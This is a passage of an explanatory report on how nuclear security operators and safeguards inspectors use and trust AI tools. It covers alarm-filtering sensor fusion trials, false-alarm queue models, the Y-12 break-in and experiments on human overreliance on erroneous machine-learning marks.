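# AI tools for nuclear security personnel: how operators trust, understand and oversee them

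## What do nuclear security personnel do, and where does AI enter their work?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage or unauthorised access involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Security personnel watch alarm screens, guard gates, search vehicles, vet employees and keep count of material. A few of them, and more of the international inspectors who check the same material, now use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is software trained on examples to pick out an intruder, an unusual record or a few seconds of activity in months of video.

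The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear technology, defines nuclear security by intent. Its definition covers only "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" (quoted in Nilsson, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*). The wording may change. According to WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's institute, the IAEA was revising its foundational security documents in 2025.

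Nuclear security shares buildings, and often cameras, with two neighbouring fields, safety and safeguards. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) discusses both. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm they do. Safeguards usually means international verification, mainly by the IAEA, that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A pump that fails is a safety problem, an employee who disables the pump is a security problem, and a government that moves spent fuel to an undeclared plant is a safeguards problem. The fields also answer to different authorities. Nilsson stresses that security remains a national responsibility, and the IAEA provides guidance, training and peer review.

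### The people

US rules describe the jobs of nuclear security personnel fairly fully. According to *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025), every reactor operator must have an approved security plan, a training and qualification programme, a cybersecurity plan, and a programme for deciding whom to let in.

Operators in the central alarm station, the security control room, assess alarms and call the response force. Guards patrol, hold fixed posts and respond. Access-control and screening staff check identities, search people, vehicles and materials, and arrange escorts for visitors. Personnel-security officers judge whether an applicant or employee is trustworthy enough for access. Material accountants keep the ledger of nuclear material and reconcile it with measurements.

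Safeguards inspectors work for outside bodies, either the IAEA or Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Their workload explains their interest in automation. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

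### Physical protection, step by step

Physical protection is the part of nuclear security made up of sensors, barriers, guards and the procedures that coordinate them. It works in four steps.

Detection begins when a sensor registers something at the perimeter or a door. US guidance, reviewed in Horowitz's *Topical Report for DMA* (2026), sets a standard of 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence. Real intruders almost never come, so licensees stage intrusions, and 30 detections in 30 attempts meet the standard. A sensor that detected only 90% of intruders would detect all 30 attempts about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30 is 0.042).

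*Assessment* is the step in which a person finds out what caused an alarm. In the camera method described in US guidance, the alarm station receives a recording of the event that triggered the alarm and the moments just before it. Two US agencies define detection differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, counts the sensor's signal as detection, whereas the Department of Energy calls that signal "sensing" and counts it as detection only once somebody has assessed it.

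*Delay.* Fences, doors and locks slow the intruder down.

*Response.* Guards arrive and stop the intruder.

Delay counts only once somebody knows about the intruder, because no guards are on the way before then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the barriers on a route hold an intruder for twelve minutes in total and the guards need eight minutes to arrive. If the operator confirms the alarm at minute two, ten minutes of delay remain and the guards arrive with two minutes to spare. If the operator confirms it at minute six, the guards arrive two minutes too late, even though the barriers held just as long.

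A decision-support tool, meaning software whose output informs a person's decision, can affect the same sum by changing when an alarm is confirmed. It can bring the confirmed alarm forward by detecting an event earlier or making assessment quicker, but it can also delay it if the operator hesitates over a confusing output or wrongly dismisses the event.

### Where AI comes in, and how far it has got

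The clearest case of AI in routine use is in safeguards. Euratom inspectors in Luxembourg review surveillance footage to confirm that only activities the plant declared took place between inspections. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built them a tool that marks the periods when something relevant may have happened, and by May 2026 the inspectors were rolling it out across the EU. According to the Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the number of events for focused manual review over six months from 700 to 11.

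*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works. No ready-made model recognises the relevant objects, and facilities differ too much for one model to fit all. So the inspectors train a small yes-or-no classifier for each camera and area of interest, on top of a general vision model. The software selects images for them to label and applies each label to similar images. The developers tested the tool at the inspectorates and say that it still finds everything that matters. That claim is important because inspectors no longer look closely at 689 of the 700 events. The 98% saving is the developers' own figure, and its value depends on how many of those 689 events are relevant.

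*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the IAEA's summary of its January 2025 workshop, reports that AI has already improved the review of footage and the sorting of open-source information. It rules out using AI to replace inspectors or to recommend safeguards conclusions.

Tools for perimeter alarms need further work. Deliberate Motion Analytics, an algorithm from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, fuses signals from radar, lidar (ranging by laser), video and other sensors to distinguish purposeful movement from rain or swaying foliage. It decides case by case whether several sensors must agree or one is enough. Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, reports 35 detections in 35 attempts for each of four kinds of staged intrusion, which supports a detection probability of at least 92%. In a separate series of 95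 drone flights, fusion cut one radar's nuisance alarms (alarms with a harmless cause) from 509 a day to 4. These are good results for the sensor system, but the count of nuisance alarms beside the staged intrusions covers only 28 hours, too short a period to represent a year's weather, and none of the figures measure how operators perform with the system.

The algorithm is also not ready for a US power plant. Horowitz concludes that before using it for detection and assessment, a plant would need performance testing and either exemptions from current rules or approved alternatives to them. Sandia expects to finish commercialising it in September 2028. Sandia has also evaluated a commercial lidar sensor and in July 2025 was about to try it at a reactor site, according to Nuclear News' *Sandia and Aeva evaluate intrusion detection system* (2025), so this counts as a pilot. The Security Industry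 Association's conference session *From Noise to Intelligence* advertises computer vision and models that combine images with language at high-security sites, including US government facilities, but this trade claim does not establish that nuclear plants use them.

The evidence on AI for screening is mostly research. Nilsson lists image recognition at access points as a possible benefit. At an IAEA *Technical Meeting on the Application of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security* (2025), Turkish researchers presented a network that identifies mixtures of five radioactive isotopes from their gamma spectra. It scored 0.994 on a measure that combines misses and false positives, where 1 is perfect. A Malaysian team described an early-stage robot for inspecting suspicious objects. Thailand has gone further with software that gives responders a likely radionuclide and a confidence level when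 they load a photograph of a suspect object. Since 2021, 334 people from 39 organisations have trained on it, though its developers gave no accuracy figure.

At the same meeting, a proposal from Ghana would use AI to search for insiders, employees who abuse legitimate access, by combining access logs, camera footage and behaviour patterns. There is even less evidence of AI in nuclear material accounting. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* (2025) lists material control on the meeting's agenda, but a concrete example from late 2026 involves digital records, which an AI anomaly detector would need but which are not AI themselves. *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (WAM, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' regulator described the digital transformation of its accounting and control systems.

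Language models, which generate text in answer to questions, have entered the nuclear industry through office work. Verma and Williams cite ChatOPG, which the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation built with Microsoft, as an example of adoption. It is meant for the utility's staff in general, so it offers little evidence about the use of language models in alarm stations. For safeguards, the IAEA's 2025 workshop was still discussing ideas to explore, such as searching images by typing a question, and it warned that such models have a persistent tendency to give plausible but wrong answers.

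As of late 2026, AI video review for safeguards is in use, AI perimeter sensors are in trials, and most other applications are still in research. *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025) suggests that adoption will stay uneven. Its industry survey found growing interest in using AI to cut costs and reduce human error, but also worries about explainability and workforce readiness.

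### Trust, and what people do with it

Whether any of these tools helps depends on when people rely on it. The standard terms for describing this reliance come from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

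In their account, trust is an attitude. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the tool, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but still go along with it because thirty other alarms are waiting. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. This report uses "acceptance" to mean going along with a tool's output in a given case, which researchers at Sandia call "compliance".

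Overreliance means accepting a wrong output that one could have checked. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called this misuse, and used disuse for rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefit. In an alarm station, misuse would be dismissing an alarm caused by a real intruder because the software scored the event as harmless, and disuse would be ignoring a good detector after a week of false alarms.

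Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the tool can do. Overtrust exceeds the tool's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, so that a large difference in capability makes a large difference in trust, and that it should be specific to each function or component. The Euratom tool, for example, has a separate classifier for every camera, so reliability may differ between cameras. If it does, an inspector with a single level of trust for the whole system will trust some classifiers too much or too little.

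### Four outcomes

A decision about whether something is a threat has four possible outcomes. The person or tool can report a real threat (a hit), fail to report one (a miss), report a threat that isn't there (a false positive), or correctly dismiss a harmless event (a correct rejection). Hits and misses alone cannot show how well an operator distinguishes threats from harmless events, because an operator who calls everything a threat never misses one.

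Signal detection theory separately measures how well operators distinguish real threats from other events and how readily they call a threat, which raw counts mix together. Each event gives the operator an impression of how threatening it looks, and the operator calls a threat when that impression passes a cut-off. Real threats look more threatening on average than other events, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the position of the cut-off, and a negative value means the operator readily calls threats. If H is the hit rate, F the false-positive rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

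The invented figures below are for 1,000 events, of which 10 are real threats.

| Operator | Hits | Misses | False positives | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to call a threat | 9 | 1 | 198 | 792 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Slow to call a threat | 8 | 2 | 99 | 891 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| With a better camera picture | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The operator who is quick to say yes and the one who is slow to do so are equally good at telling threats from harmless events. If a supervisor urges the slow one to be more vigilant, the result may be one more hit, but with 99 more false positives. Only the better picture improves detection without this increase in false positives. A tool can help people see better or merely make them more willing to say yes, and researchers can't tell which has happened if they measure only hits.

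### Why the work is hard to design for

Even with the better picture, 99 of the 108 reported threats are harmless. A base rate (the share of all cases that are real threats) of one in a hundred is also unrealistically high for a nuclear site. At one in 100,000, with the same skill, about one report in 11,000 would be real. US guidance sets a goal of at most one nuisance alarm and one false alarm (an alarm with no identifiable cause) per day in each zone, with zones up to 100 metres long. A square site with 400-metre sides has 16 such zones, so it could meet the goal and still have 32 alarms a day, or about 11,700 a year, even though its operators may never see an attack.

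Operators learn how far to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong, but they don't always find out. An operator who dismisses an alarm caused by a fox can see the fox on camera, while one who dismisses an alarm caused by a real but unsuccessful probe may never learn of the mistake. Staged tests fill part of this gap by showing whether the sensor fired, but they don't show whether the operator would have believed the alarm on a wet night after forty false ones.

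A miss is also more serious than a false positive, because it could end in theft or sabotage, while a false positive takes only a few minutes and some patience. This difference can tempt people to set every tool to report on the slightest suspicion. The table shows the effect of doing so.

The remaining difficulty is a lack of usable data. A model needs examples of what it is meant to detect, and attacks provide almost none. Existing examples are often confidential, as are the details of a site's protection, and Nilsson warns that predictive tools become unreliable when data are insufficient or unauthenticated. Secrecy also limits research on personnel, because a university laboratory cannot easily use an alarm station or publish how often its operators fail.

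Much of the direct evidence on how people use such tools comes from experiments modelled on the tasks of a safeguards inspector, such as checking seals or searching images, often with members of the public as participants. These experiments are relevant to security personnel because an alarm-station operator and an inspector both search many harmless images for a rare one that shows a problem. In both jobs, software suggests an answer, but the person has to make the decision.

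Inspectors and alarm-station operators differ in how much time they have and in what follows from a mistake. Inspectors in a review room can replay footage from weeks ago, ask a colleague or request another visit, and a false positive means only that they take a second look. An alarm-station operator has perhaps a minute, and a false positive may send out armed guards. Inspectors are also checking the conduct of a state, whereas operators are watching for an intruder or an insider. Experimental findings about how a marked image shifts someone's judgement should carry over reasonably well. Findings about speed, fatigue or willingness to overrule the software carry over much less, especially when the participants are volunteers at home with no training, no shift partner and no job at stake.

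## How do false alarms wear down an operator, and can AI reduce them?

At a site with 40 perimeter zones, the US design goal of one false and one nuisance alarm per zone per day allows 80 harmless alarms a day, or 29,200 a year. If a real intruder came once every ten years (an invented rate), about one alarm in 292,000 would be real.

The goal, which Horowitz traces to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), is hard to meet. Russell notes in his test plan that sites with current commercial sensors typically get more nuisance alarms in harsh weather. His example is a radar screen during a brief shower, with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. Lowering the sensitivity would clear the screen, but a sensor has to be sensitive to detect a stealthy intruder. Sites that want better detection therefore get more nuisance alarms, which someone has to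 work through.

### Alarms as a queue

Designers of physical protection usually calculate the chance of detecting an intruder by multiplying the chance that the sensor fires by the chance that the operator judges the cause correctly. This assumes that operators can start assessing every alarm as soon as it arrives and never ignore one. In *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization of Physical Security Systems*, Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016) replaced that assumption with a queue, in which alarms may have to wait for an operator.

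In the model, alarms arrive at random and independently of one another, and operators assess them in order of arrival. Each assessment takes 45 seconds, so one person working for 24 hours without a break could assess at most 1,920 alarms, which is not a realistic workload. The model adds one second for switching from another task, plus a delay for distrust that depends on the number of alarms the operator receives each day. This delay is zero for up to 960 alarms, 10 seconds per alarm for 961 to 1,920, and 20 seconds per alarm above that.

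The imaginary site is a square with 400-metre sides, three fences and 272 sensors around a single target. Raising each sensor's chance of detecting an intruder from 30% to 90% also raises its alarms from 1 to 10 a day, so the site's daily total goes from 272 to 2,720. At 46 seconds each, 2,720 alarms take 125,120 seconds to handle, which is 1.45 times the 86,400 seconds in a day. One operator could not keep up, and the queue would keep growing. Two operators could keep up, and each would be busy 72% of the time. If distrust made them spend 10 more seconds on each alarm, they would be busy 88% of the time. With 20 more seconds, the work would take 104% of their time and they would fall behind.

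Waiting also grows much faster than workload. For one operator, the average wait before an assessment starts is

W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2

where S is the time each alarm takes, ρ is the share of the day that alarms fill, and C is the standard deviation of assessment times divided by their mean (0.1 in the model). At 1,500 alarms a day and 46 seconds each, alarms fill 80% of the operator's day and the average wait is about a minute and a half. Ten seconds of hesitation per alarm takes the share to 97% and the wait to more than 16 minutes. In the earlier example of a protected route, the barriers held an intruder for only twelve.

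Bandlow and colleagues measured the damage by the probability of interruption, the chance that guards reach a detected intruder before the intruder reaches the target. Guards in the model need 70 seconds on average. With three operators, the probability was 0.9992 in the best design. With one operator and the sensors at their most sensitive, it fell to zero. Distrust greatly reduced the probability for two operators at the highest alarm rate, but made no difference for three or more because each operator never had enough alarms to start hesitating.

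Adding sensors can make a site less secure if the number of operators stays the same. Bandlow and colleagues compared a design with 324 sensors to one with 184, asking which could reach an interruption probability of 0.8. If operators never misjudged an alarm, two of them could reach it with the smaller design, at much lower cost. With the larger design, two operators did better while sensitivity was low, but received more alarms than they could handle as it rose. When operators judged only 60% of alarms correctly, the smaller design never reached 0.8, while the larger one did with four operators, at a ten-year cost of $105 million. The right design therefore depends on how accurately operators assess alarms, and Bandlow and colleagues found little data on that.

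All these inputs are explicitly notional, and the alarm rate calls for the most caution. The model's worst case is 85 times the 32 harmless alarms a day that the US goal allows for a perimeter of that size. At the 40-zone site that meets the goal, 80 alarms would take about an hour of one person's day, with hardly any queue. But the model is probably too optimistic about bad weather, because it treats alarms as arriving independently, while a squall sets off many sensors together. One operator would need 77 minutes to assess the 100 alarms from Russell's brief shower in the order they arrived. In practice, an operator might assess the most worrying alarm first, which the model doesn't allow.

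### What repeated false alarms do to trust

The delays of 10 and 20 seconds are guesses too, but experiments support the idea that distrust slows people down. Bandlow and colleagues cite studies of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond more slowly to a system that is often wrong. Some people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are real, so if three in ten are real, they respond to about three in ten. In extreme cases, people ignore alarms or switch them off. In one of the cited experiments, trust suffered most once the system's reliability fell below 90%.

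If reliability means the share of alarms that are real, no perimeter system comes near 90%. Operators who applied response matching literally would ignore practically every alarm, which their procedures forbid. The laboratory tasks were also unlike an alarm operator's work, as Bandlow and colleagues point out, so the direction of the effect should carry over to an alarm station better than its size.

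The cause of a false alarm probably also affects how much an operator trusts the sensor. An operator who sees a fox on camera learns that the sensor detects moving animals, which is some reason to think it would detect a moving person. An alarm with no visible cause gives no such reassurance, and US guidance treats it as a possible sign of a fault in that stretch of the perimeter. Operators at a site where wildlife sets off the alarms could therefore trust their sensors much more than operators at a site where bad wiring causes the same number of harmless alarms.

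### Looking for something that is almost never there

Operators can also miss an intruder even when they respond promptly to every alarm and look at every picture. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues studied this effect at Sandia with alarm stations in mind in *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021).

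In Speed and colleagues' first experiment, participants looked at 1,000 displays over about two hours, searching for a perfect letter T among Ls. Each person worked at one of four base rates, with the target appearing in 500 of the displays, in 100, in 10, or only in the last one. As expected, detection got worse as targets became rarer, and participants became more likely to answer "no threat". The researchers attribute the prevalence effect mainly to this response bias, which people develop as they learn how unlikely a target is.

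A change in bias alone can make an operator miss many more threats. The slower of the two equally skilled operators in the earlier table had a sensitivity of 2.12 and a bias of 0.22, and caught 80% of threats. If months of harmless alarms raised that operator's bias to 1.0 without changing sensitivity, the hit rate would fall to 52%. False positives would also fall, from 10% to 2%, so a supervisor who counted only unnecessary call-outs would think the operator had improved.

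The group that saw a single target in 1,000 displays worked in the conditions closest to those of an alarm station, but its results are the hardest to interpret because sensitivity and bias cannot be calculated from one target per person. The last display contained a target for everybody, and the pattern of detection on it was not what the researchers had expected. Other laboratories have tested a slightly lower base rate, 0.078%, and Speed and colleagues report that detection at that rate was below 27%. They warn against applying such figures directly to security work, where operational details make a large difference.

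Their second experiment was meant to address that. It used the same four base rates, but for each alarm on a simulated perimeter, participants now saw video of the five seconds before and after it, a live view, and a map showing the sector and the camera's direction. Birds, other animals and weather caused the nuisance alarms. The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff. Twelve people took part, about three per base rate if the groups were equal, and the attackers proved too easy to spot. Bias still moved in the expected direction. With so few people and such easy videos, the result is a reason to repeat the experiment with real operators, but it is weak evidence about how often they miss intruders.

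### The break-in at Y-12

The best-documented failure of this kind involved no AI. Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and defaced the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The site was spending about $150 million on security that year. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) shows that most of the failure came after sensors had reported the intrusion.

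Staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer checked the zone with a movable camera, although policy called for a fixed one, and did not notice the trespassers in the picture. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard hammering on the outer wall assumed it was maintenance workers, who, the officers said, often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to reach the scene told investigators that he noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

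Poor maintenance had made alarms harder to assess. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not classify cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait, and its periodic tests checked only that a device was sending a feed, not that all its features worked. Officers often discovered that equipment was broken when they tried to use it. Until it was repaired, the site relied on substitute measures, such as sending an officer to check each alarm in the affected area.

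It is unclear how far false alarms were to blame, and the inspector general published no alarm counts. A senior security official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which owns the site, said that overuse of substitute measures, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. That is one official's opinion in hindsight, though Y-12 did later add features to reduce false alarms. The officers' behaviour also looks like the bias in Sandia's experiments, since they found a harmless explanation for each of the alarm, the picture and the sound of a hammer.

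A review two months before the break-in concluded that the systems at Y-12 gave a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) now teaches that "no assessment = no detection". Better software on the fence might have given the officers fewer reasons to assume that an alarm meant nothing, but it would not have fixed the camera or sent an officer sooner.

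### How Deliberate Motion Analytics filters alarms

Deliberate Motion Analytics, the Sandia algorithm introduced earlier, is designed to remove nuisance alarms before they reach the operator. As Russell describes it, each sensor reports "hits" where it detects something, and a radar in the rain produces thousands of them. The algorithm groups hits from different sensors that are close together in time and space into tracks, which are possible paths of a single moving object, and examines each track's direction and speed. Hits from rain don't progress in any direction, and grass in the wind moves back and forth, but a person approaching a fence produces a line of hits that advances. The algorithm raises an alarm only when a track shows deliberate motion towards the site. It then closes an ordinary alarm switch, which existing consoles can read, and a camera turns to show the operator the spot.

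Combining sensors normally means trading detection against nuisance alarms. Suppose two independent sensors each detect 90% of intruders. If both must fire before an alarm sounds, most nuisance alarms disappear, but detection drops to 81%. If either is enough, detection rises to 99%, but the operator gets the nuisance alarms from both. Deliberate Motion Analytics makes this choice case by case. It also uses multi-hypothesis tracking, which keeps several explanations of the same hits open until later hits favour one of them. This takes a little time, because a single hit cannot show where something is going. Sandia's design for a small reactor has a clear zone 40 metres wide, compared with 9 metres in the traditional design, which leaves more room for a track to form.

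### What the trials found

*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) summarises four trials, two of them at working power plants. In October 2023, Russell added results from a single detection zone.

| Trial | Length | Nuisance alarms from the sensors alone | Nuisance alarms after fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, 2015 | July to December | Over 150,000 | 1 |
| Desert, beyond the fence | 28 hours | Over 150,000 | 0 |
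| D.C. Cook plant, Lake Michigan shore, 2022 | 61 hours | Thousands | None from weather or waves; too many from wildlife to meet the standard |
| Waterford plant, rainy season, 2022 | 15 days | Thousands from rain, hundreds from birds | None from rain; under 1 a day from birds |
| Single detection zone | 23.9 days | Not given | 20, all from wildlife |

The algorithm achieved this while still detecting intruders. In the area the sensors covered, it exceeded the Department of Energy's detection requirements in the first, second and fourth trials, and at D.C. Cook it did so for all but one type of staged intrusion. It missed no intrusions in the single-zone tests.

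Russell gives the same count of raw alarms, over 150,000, for a six-month trial and a 28-hour trial. Both may be right, but the count is worth checking before quoting a percentage reduction. The 28-hour trial recorded no nuisance alarms, but it was too short to show that a zone meets the goal of one a day. If nuisance alarms arrive at random, a system that averaged 2.5 a day would still have none in 28 hours about 5% of the time. The 15 days at Waterford are better evidence, and they included heavy rain.

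The comparison with raw sensor output also overstates the algorithm's benefit, because no site would run a radar that sent its operators thousands of alarms whenever it rained. It would lower the radar's sensitivity or not buy it. A plant needs to know how the fused system compares with its existing fence sensors, in both nuisance alarms and detection, over the same months. The raw counts do show, however, that the algorithm makes very sensitive sensors usable. On one rainy day, the radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms and the fused system produced none. At 46 seconds per alarm, an operator would have needed about 64 hours to assess them all.

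Wildlife is the main remaining problem, because a deer crossing a field moves deliberately. The single zone averaged 0.8 nuisance alarms a day, which is within the US goal, but 40 zones like it would still give operators about 12,000 alarms from animals a year. These should at least be quick to assess if the camera is working. The evidence so far supports a large reduction in weather alarms and a smaller, site-dependent one in animal alarms.

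### Why the regulator wants to see it attacked

A filter meant to reduce false alarms can also discard the sensor hits from a real intruder, so that no alarm sounds and the operator has nothing to assess. Software that marks a suspected intruder on a picture can mislead the operator too, but it leaves the picture for someone to check. Staged walks and crawls show how the filter handles the intrusions its designers thought of, but they predict less well how it would handle an intruder who has studied it.

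This seems to be what concerned the NRC. When Sandia presented its results in July 2024, the NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment to check whether the algorithm had unacceptable weaknesses that earlier tests had missed. Under Russell's plan, Sandia's specialists and the developers will attack the system first, followed by teams from other agencies. The NRC's security specialists are the only outside group that must take part under the plan. For every successful intrusion, the teams will establish whether a sensor or the algorithm failed, because another sensor may make up for a sensor failure. The assessment covers only physical intrusion. A cyber assessment has to wait until the developers have rewritten the software, which was still development code in 2025.

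In April 2026 Sandia said the assessment was in progress and due to finish in June. By August the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Physical Security* list of reports included the plan but no results. This doesn't mean that the algorithm did badly or that the work is late, because Russell expected the findings to go into a controlled report, possibly with a classified appendix, and it would be unwise to publish any serious weakness. But outsiders cannot yet count the assessment as evidence in the algorithm's favour.

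The rules the algorithm must satisfy are also unsettled. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls the 1997 guide "technically out of date" and says it does not account for new technologies. The agency proposed a replacement in its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2023), which Horowitz still listed as forthcoming in April 2026. The draft would require both the plant and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, to test a new kind of system before the NRC considers it. Horowitz also expects difficulty because the 1997 guide calls for operators to monitor each zone separately, whereas Sandia designed the algorithm to watch the full circle around a site.

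New regulations may make all this outdated. The NRC proposed a major rewrite of its security regulations in June 2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). The group, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and security, says the rewrite would let owners dramatically weaken their plants' protection.

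### Can there be too few alarms?

Fewer nuisance alarms would shorten the queue and should reduce distrust, but real threats would still be rare among the remaining alarms. Suppose an algorithm removed 99% of the harmless alarms at the 40-zone site, leaving 292 a year. With one intruder every ten years, about one alarm in 2,900 would be real, still a lower rate than any tested in Sandia's experiment. For one alarm in 100 to be real, the site could have only about ten harmless alarms a year, or about two for each of the five shift teams.

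When false alarms become rare, operators lack practice. Speed and colleagues observe that operators who received alarms only for actual attacks might never see one in their careers. Harmless alarms are a nuisance, but they keep operators used to calling up the right camera, reading a poor picture at night and making a decision. An operator who has not done this for months may be slow in a real attack, which would delay the response just as a longer queue of alarms would. Bandlow and colleagues say researchers still need to measure how attention declines over a long watch in alarm stations, so nobody can say at what alarm rate the loss of practice begins to outweigh the relief from false alarms.

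Managers could also cancel out the benefit by cutting staff. Sandia promotes the algorithm partly on cost, with an estimated saving of 40% on a perimeter, and Bandlow and colleagues write that sites are looking for technology that lets them employ fewer people. A site that went from three operators to one because there were usually few alarms would be short of operators on a night when a sensor failed or a herd of deer came through. The queue model suggests setting staff numbers for the busiest hour rather than the average day.

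Staged alarms are the obvious way to keep operators in practice, and plants already produce them. Under one of the testing programmes in US guidance, staff test every zone once a week, which at a 40-zone site means about 2,080 tests a year. If some of these tests were unannounced and the site recorded what the operator decided, staff would get practice and the site would get the figures on assessment accuracy that Bandlow and colleagues could not find. The site would need to watch the proportion of tests, though. With only 292 harmless alarms a year, seven in every eight alarms would be tests, and operators might come to assume that any alarm was another test, much as the officers at Y-12 assumed that the hammering was maintenance.

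## What happens to human judgement when the AI is wrong?

A person can check the spots that software marks as suspicious in a picture, but this protects a site only if the person notices when a mark is wrong or missing. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have measured how often people notice such errors, with safeguards inspectors in mind. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed figures, from an analysis of five experiments with 1,435 participants in total.

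### Searching for a T among Ls

Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background. The target was a T with a centred crossbar, and the other letters had off-centre crossbars that made them look a little like Ls. The letters pointed in four directions, and some barely stood out from the background. Participants clicked "target present" or "target absent" and got no feedback. Each participant saw 120 images, most of which contained a target.

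In the baseline experiment, people searched without help. In the other four, a blue box marked the letter that a machine learning algorithm had supposedly identified as a T, and no box meant that it had supposedly found none. There was no algorithm; the researchers placed the boxes themselves to set the error rate exactly and ensure that the images the "tool" got wrong were no harder than the rest. The instructions warned that the boxes might not always be accurate.

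The tool could make three kinds of error. In a false positive, it drew a box around an L in an image with no T. In a miss, it drew no box in an image that contained a T. In a misplaced mark, it drew a box around an L in an image that had a T somewhere else.

One experiment (208 people) varied the tool's accuracy from 50% to 95%, with equal numbers of the three types of error. Another (587 people) used tools that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate and varied the mix of errors. The last two (303 and 300 people) used the same three accuracy levels and changed the instructions.

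All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $2 each. In the baseline experiment, the researchers excluded 21 of 58 people, mostly for clicking at random. For the accuracy experiment, they therefore admitted only workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, given for consistently good work. There were too few masters for the later experiments, so the researchers went back to using general workers. This change affects how almost every result should be interpreted.

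### Better tools, and less for people to add

People without a tool classified 80% of the images correctly. They found about 74% of the targets and correctly dismissed about 90% of the images that had none. The table shows how people did with a tool. Its second column gives the score someone would get by accepting every output, answering "target present" whenever there is a box and "target absent" whenever there isn't. That score is higher than the tool's accuracy because a box in the wrong place still leads to the right answer if the image contains a target.

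| Tool accuracy | Accepting every output | Master workers | General workers (instruction experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% | not tested |
| 60% | 73% | 88% | not tested |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 80–86% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 86–89% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 91–94% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | not tested |

More accurate tools led to more accurate answers in all four experiments, but people contributed less as the tools improved. Master workers did 20 points better with the worst tool than if they had accepted every answer it gave, but had no such advantage with the best one. General workers had hardly any advantage with any of the tools. They caught some of the tool's errors but made about as many mistakes of their own.

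Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues conclude in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* that even a tool that is right only half the time is useful. They advise developers to aim for reasonable performance and not to pursue small improvements beyond it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it compares master workers who had the tool with general workers who didn't. General workers with a 70% accurate tool scored between 80% and 91% across the later conditions, so at worst they gained nothing. With a 90% accurate tool they scored between 91% and 95%, a clear gain.

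The next table shows how often people overcame the tool's errors.

| | 70% tool | 80% tool | 90% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters, mixed errors: false positives rejected | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Masters, mixed errors: missed targets found | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| General workers, only false positives: rejected | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| General workers, only misses: found | 48% | 43% | 37% |

When the tool missed a target, people were less likely to find it than people who had no tool. General workers found 74% of targets on their own. When a tool's only errors were misses, those using it found at most 48% of the targets it missed. This is the most reliable result in the study, and it holds in every condition with figures for misses.

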